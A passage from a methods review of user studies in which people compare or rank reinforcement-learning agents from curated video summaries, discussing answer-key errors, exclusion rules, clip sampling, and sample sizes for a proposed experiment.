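| Dodge and colleagues | 10 | 6 | Better neighbour won 53% to 91% of games | Nothing | Whole ranking | One condition | 2 of 10 rankings perfect |
| Du and colleagues | 40 | 3 | Better robot earned 30% to 115% more | Random crowds | Pairs, then whole ranking | Not stated, probably within-subject | Pairs 95% against 54%, rankings 65% against 30% |

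### How far apart the agents are

Judging by the Pac-Man pairs, curation can help most when the gap between the agents is moderate. The choice of agents can therefore raise or lower everyone's accuracy and make the benefit of curation look larger or smaller.

The percentages in the gap column are a poor guide to how hard the agents are to rank, because they depend on where zero sits on the scoring scale. If Du and colleagues had given every robot 20 extra points per run, the best robot's lead over the worst would have fallen from 115% to 38% without any change in behaviour.

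A better measure is how often the stronger agent does better in a single run, which the board-game study's win rates already show. In Pac-Man, the strong agent averaged 1,094 points more than the middle one. If each agent's scores had a standard deviation of 1,000 points, the strong agent would outscore the middle one in 78% of single-game comparisons, but with a standard deviation of 2,000, it would do so in only 65%. Amir and Amir don't report the spread, so the gap could have been easy or hard for viewers to see.

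### Errors in the answer key

The correct order of the two weaker Frogger agents is uncertain because each agent's average came from only ten games. With 1,000 games each, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be a tenth as large. This is the easiest flaw to fix, since a simulator can play the extra games without any participants.

An error in the answer key lowers measured accuracy more for rankings than for pairwise choices, so it can make ranking look much harder than it is. If people judge each of three pairs correctly 90% of the time, but the key has two neighbouring agents the wrong way round, their measured accuracy on pairs falls to (90 + 90 + 10)/3 = 63%. If 80% of people rank the agents in the true order, the experimenter will mark all of them wrong, and measured exact-order accuracy can be no higher than 20%.

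*CoArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for AI systems that operate computers, gives a range of ranks wherever the data can't separate two systems. In its example, one system holds ranks 1 to 2 and another holds ranks 1 to 3, so neither is listed as the sole winner. An experimenter could similarly count either order as correct when agents' test scores are too close to separate them.

### Screens and viewing time

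In the Frogger study, only the contrastive clips showed both agents on one screen, which probably raised accuracy with those clips. Amitai and Amir acknowledge this difference and say they knew of no other method that showed laypeople a direct comparison of two policies. They could still have matched the displays by putting the second agent in each situation that HIGHLIGHTS picked and showing what it did.

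Longer viewing should also help, but the clip studies limited the number of clips or steps rather than viewing time. Du and colleagues used six clips for each method and claim good results within a limited viewing time, but don't report how long the clips lasted. A run could end early when a robot reached its goal, so the searched and random clips may have differed in length.

The Frogger study let participants replay videos as often as they liked, so someone who found a video confusing could watch it again until it made sense. Two summaries can therefore produce the same accuracy even if one takes twice as long to understand. Recording each person's total viewing time would reveal the difference.

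### Careless answers and exclusions

Quizzes and bonuses are meant to reduce guessing. The largest possible bonus was 60% of base pay in the Pac-Man study and 10% in the Frogger study. Du and colleagues do not mention a bonus.

Guessing lowers accuracy on both tasks, but it can lower accuracy on rankings more. Suppose attentive people are right about 90% of pairs and 75% of whole rankings. If a fifth of participants guess, the figures fall to 82% and 63%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 19.

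However, participants who guessed throughout can't explain much of the gap in the crowd-robot study. If a tenth of participants had guessed and the rest had answered perfectly, accuracy on pairs would have been 95%, as Du and colleagues found with searched clips, but about 92% of rankings would have been correct, rather than the observed 65%. Participants might still have become careless by the time they reached the rankings.

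Removing careless participants after the experiment usually raises accuracy, but it can also bias comparisons between groups. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested four ways of showing what a driving agent preferred. They recruited 147 people for their first experiment and kept 115, in groups of 27 to 31. If the groups started equal, each lost between six and ten people. The group shown a confusing explanation might lose its least capable members, which would raise the group's accuracy and make the explanation look better.

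Exclusion rules can be arbitrary. Amitai and colleagues removed people who failed an attention question or finished more than two standard deviations faster than average. If the average time was 20 minutes and the standard deviation was 12, the cutoff would be −4 minutes and the speed rule would exclude no one. In the Frogger study, the minimum time depended on the length of the video. If each group had its own minimum, people who watched the slowed-down contrastive videos had to spend longer to stay in the sample. Researchers can guard against both problems by fixing the rule in advance and reporting the results with and without the excluded people.

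### When one person sees several conditions

A within-subject design compares each participant's answers across conditions, so it needs fewer participants. But what participants learn in one condition can affect their answers in the next. Someone who sees a Pac-Man agent lure ghosts in a curated clip may then look for the same skill in random clips, which would raise accuracy with the random clips and make curation look less useful.

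Amitai and colleagues asked participants to judge which rewards each agent prioritised, using videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, bar charts of expected rewards, or both.

| Explanation | Each person saw one type (115 people) | Each person saw all three (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 42% | 40% |
| Bar charts | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Practice is unlikely to explain the combination's advantage in the second experiment, even though participants always saw the combination last. People who saw only the combination in the first experiment did just as well.

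No such check exists for the crowd robots, because everyone made pairwise choices before ranking.

### Many answers about a few clips

The Pac-Man and crowd-robot results both rest on a few curated clips, and another run of the same method might produce different ones. Recruiting more participants makes the accuracy estimates for those clips more precise, but reducing the uncertainty about the method itself requires testing more clips.

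Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusions concern only the cases tested, and random if those cases represent a larger population. Researchers normally treat participants as random because they want to know about people in general, not just the 40 who took part. The same reasoning applies to clips, since someone choosing an agent will see different clips from those in the study.

Suppose a method's clips lead to 80% accuracy on average, but accuracy varies between clips with a standard deviation σ of 15 percentage points. With *C* clips and *n* independent answers about each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

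σ²/*C* + *v*/(*C* × *n*)

where *v* is the average variance of a single answer about a given clip, here 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.15² = 0.1375. Extra answers shrink only the second term.

| Clips | Answers per clip | Total answers | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | ±14 points |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | ±12 points |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | ±8 points |

With six clips, collecting ten times as many answers barely narrows the margin. Spreading the original 120 answers over 60 clips narrows it much more. Ignoring the differences between clips would give a margin of 7 points for the first row, half the true figure.

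These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that the choice of situations matters. Amitai and colleagues showed everyone the same four situations for each agent, then repeated the experiment with situations drawn according to how often the agent met them. In the repeat, combining videos and charts no longer had a significant advantage for informative situations. For less informative ones, the combination was the only explanation that did better than chance.

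In the Pac-Man study, viewers apparently saw different random clips but the same highlights for each agent. The result for random clips is therefore an average over many sets, while the result for highlights depends on one set per agent.

For the crowd robots, three pairs and two layouts gave six matched comparisons between a searched clip and a random one. Even if the searched clip did better in all six, a sign test on the clips would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03, and adding participants would not lower that value.

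To sample clips afresh, a researcher has to run the whole method again with new random numbers. For HIGHLIGHTS this means another 50 games, and for the crowd robots another tree search. A suitable model of the answers is

logit *P*(correct) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × method + *u* + *w*

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, *u* is an adjustment for the person and *w* is an adjustment for the set of clips. The model treats both adjustments as random draws, so *b*₁ measures the method's advantage with realistic uncertainty.

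Studies also need agents from more than one training run. All three crowd robots came from a single run, and another run might produce three that are easier or harder to tell apart.

Another approach is to make the summaries more stable. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* summarises a team's behaviour as a diagram of the order in which it completes tasks. Because the diagram can change between runs, the paper suggests simulating several runs and showing the most frequent diagram. However, that diagram may not be the most useful one for comparing agents.

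### A study that would isolate the gap

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that asked the same people both to compare agents in pairs and to rank them overall, and no replication of the Pac-Man, Frogger or crowd-robot experiments. The closest studies set different tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants tried to find out what made a driving agent change its behaviour, using either HIGHLIGHTS or a tool for requesting particular clips. *From Actions to Words* tested whether people could match summaries to agents, and Kompatscher and colleagues collected preferences for training a robot. Solomon and colleagues asked people to choose between two policies but not to rank three or more.

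The missing experiment would start with three agents whose order is certain from thousands of test runs. Each participant would do both the pairwise task and the ranking task, in random order. In each task, they would watch one clip of every pair of agents, with both agents on one screen and the clip played once, so the amount of viewing would be the same. They would compare the two agents after each clip in the pairwise task, but rank all three only at the end in the ranking task. The agents would have new names in the second task so that people couldn't copy their earlier answers.

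No participant should see the same clip twice, because they might remember their first answer. Each participant would therefore receive a different set of clips for each task, and another participant would receive the same two sets with the tasks swapped. Each clip would then appear equally often in both tasks.

The main result would be the share of pairs ordered correctly in each task. If the share is the same in both tasks, people judged the pairs equally well, and the lower exact-order accuracy comes from strict scoring and accumulated errors. If the share is lower for rankings, the ranking task itself made people's judgements worse.

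To help explain such a drop, a study could have a separate group watch all three clips before answering the three pairwise questions. If this group did as badly as the people who ranked the agents, memory would be the likely cause. If it did as well as the people who answered after each clip, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of combining the comparisons into one order.

Each participant would see curated clips, random clips or only the agents' success rates. Comparing the last group with the others would show how much more people learn from clips than from a few numbers. Exact success rates would reveal the correct ranking, so this group should see results from a small number of runs. For example, if two agents succeed 85% and 70% of the time, the better one will usually, but not always, lead after 20 runs each. Someone who picked the leader and guessed when the agents tied would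 be right about 87% of the time. If people who saw clips were less accurate than this, clips would be a poor way to find the more successful agent, though they might still show how each one fails.

### How many people and how many clips

Researchers in this field usually choose sample sizes by precedent. Amitai and colleagues, for instance, note that their sample size is in line with earlier studies. Dodge and colleagues warn that pairwise tests need large samples because guesses are right half the time. A study needs about 194 independent answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level.

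The proposed study has to detect a difference between two tasks, which is harder. Suppose people order 85% of pairs correctly in separate choices and 80% when ranking, so the drop δ is 0.05. The number of participants needed for each type of clip is

*N* = *s*² / (δ²/7.85 − τ²/*C*)

Here *s*² is the variance of the difference between one person's two scores, *C* is the number of clip sets, and τ is the standard deviation of the drop across clip sets. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

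A score based on three independent answers, each with an 85% chance of being right, has a variance of 0.0425. For the rankings, suppose 50% of people get every pair right, 40% get one wrong and 10% get two wrong. The mean score is then 80%, with a variance of 0.0489. If a person's two scores are unrelated, *s*² is the sum of the variances, 0.0914. The table uses an assumed τ of 5 percentage points.

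| Clip sets | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 1,330 |
| 20 | About 470 |
| 40 | About 360 |
| Any number, if all sets work equally well | About 290 |

With six sets, the variation between clips alone is too large for the study to detect a 5-point drop reliably. Using 20 sets instead of 10 reduces the number of participants needed by about 860, and making the extra clips requires only computing time. At the $4 per person that Du and colleagues paid, 470 participants would cost about $1,900 for each type of clip.

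A larger drop would be easier to detect. The crowd-robot results imply a drop of at least 7 points with searched clips, which would take about 180 people with 20 clip sets to detect. All these figures depend on the value of τ, which none of the studies in the first table reports, so a small pilot study should estimate it first.
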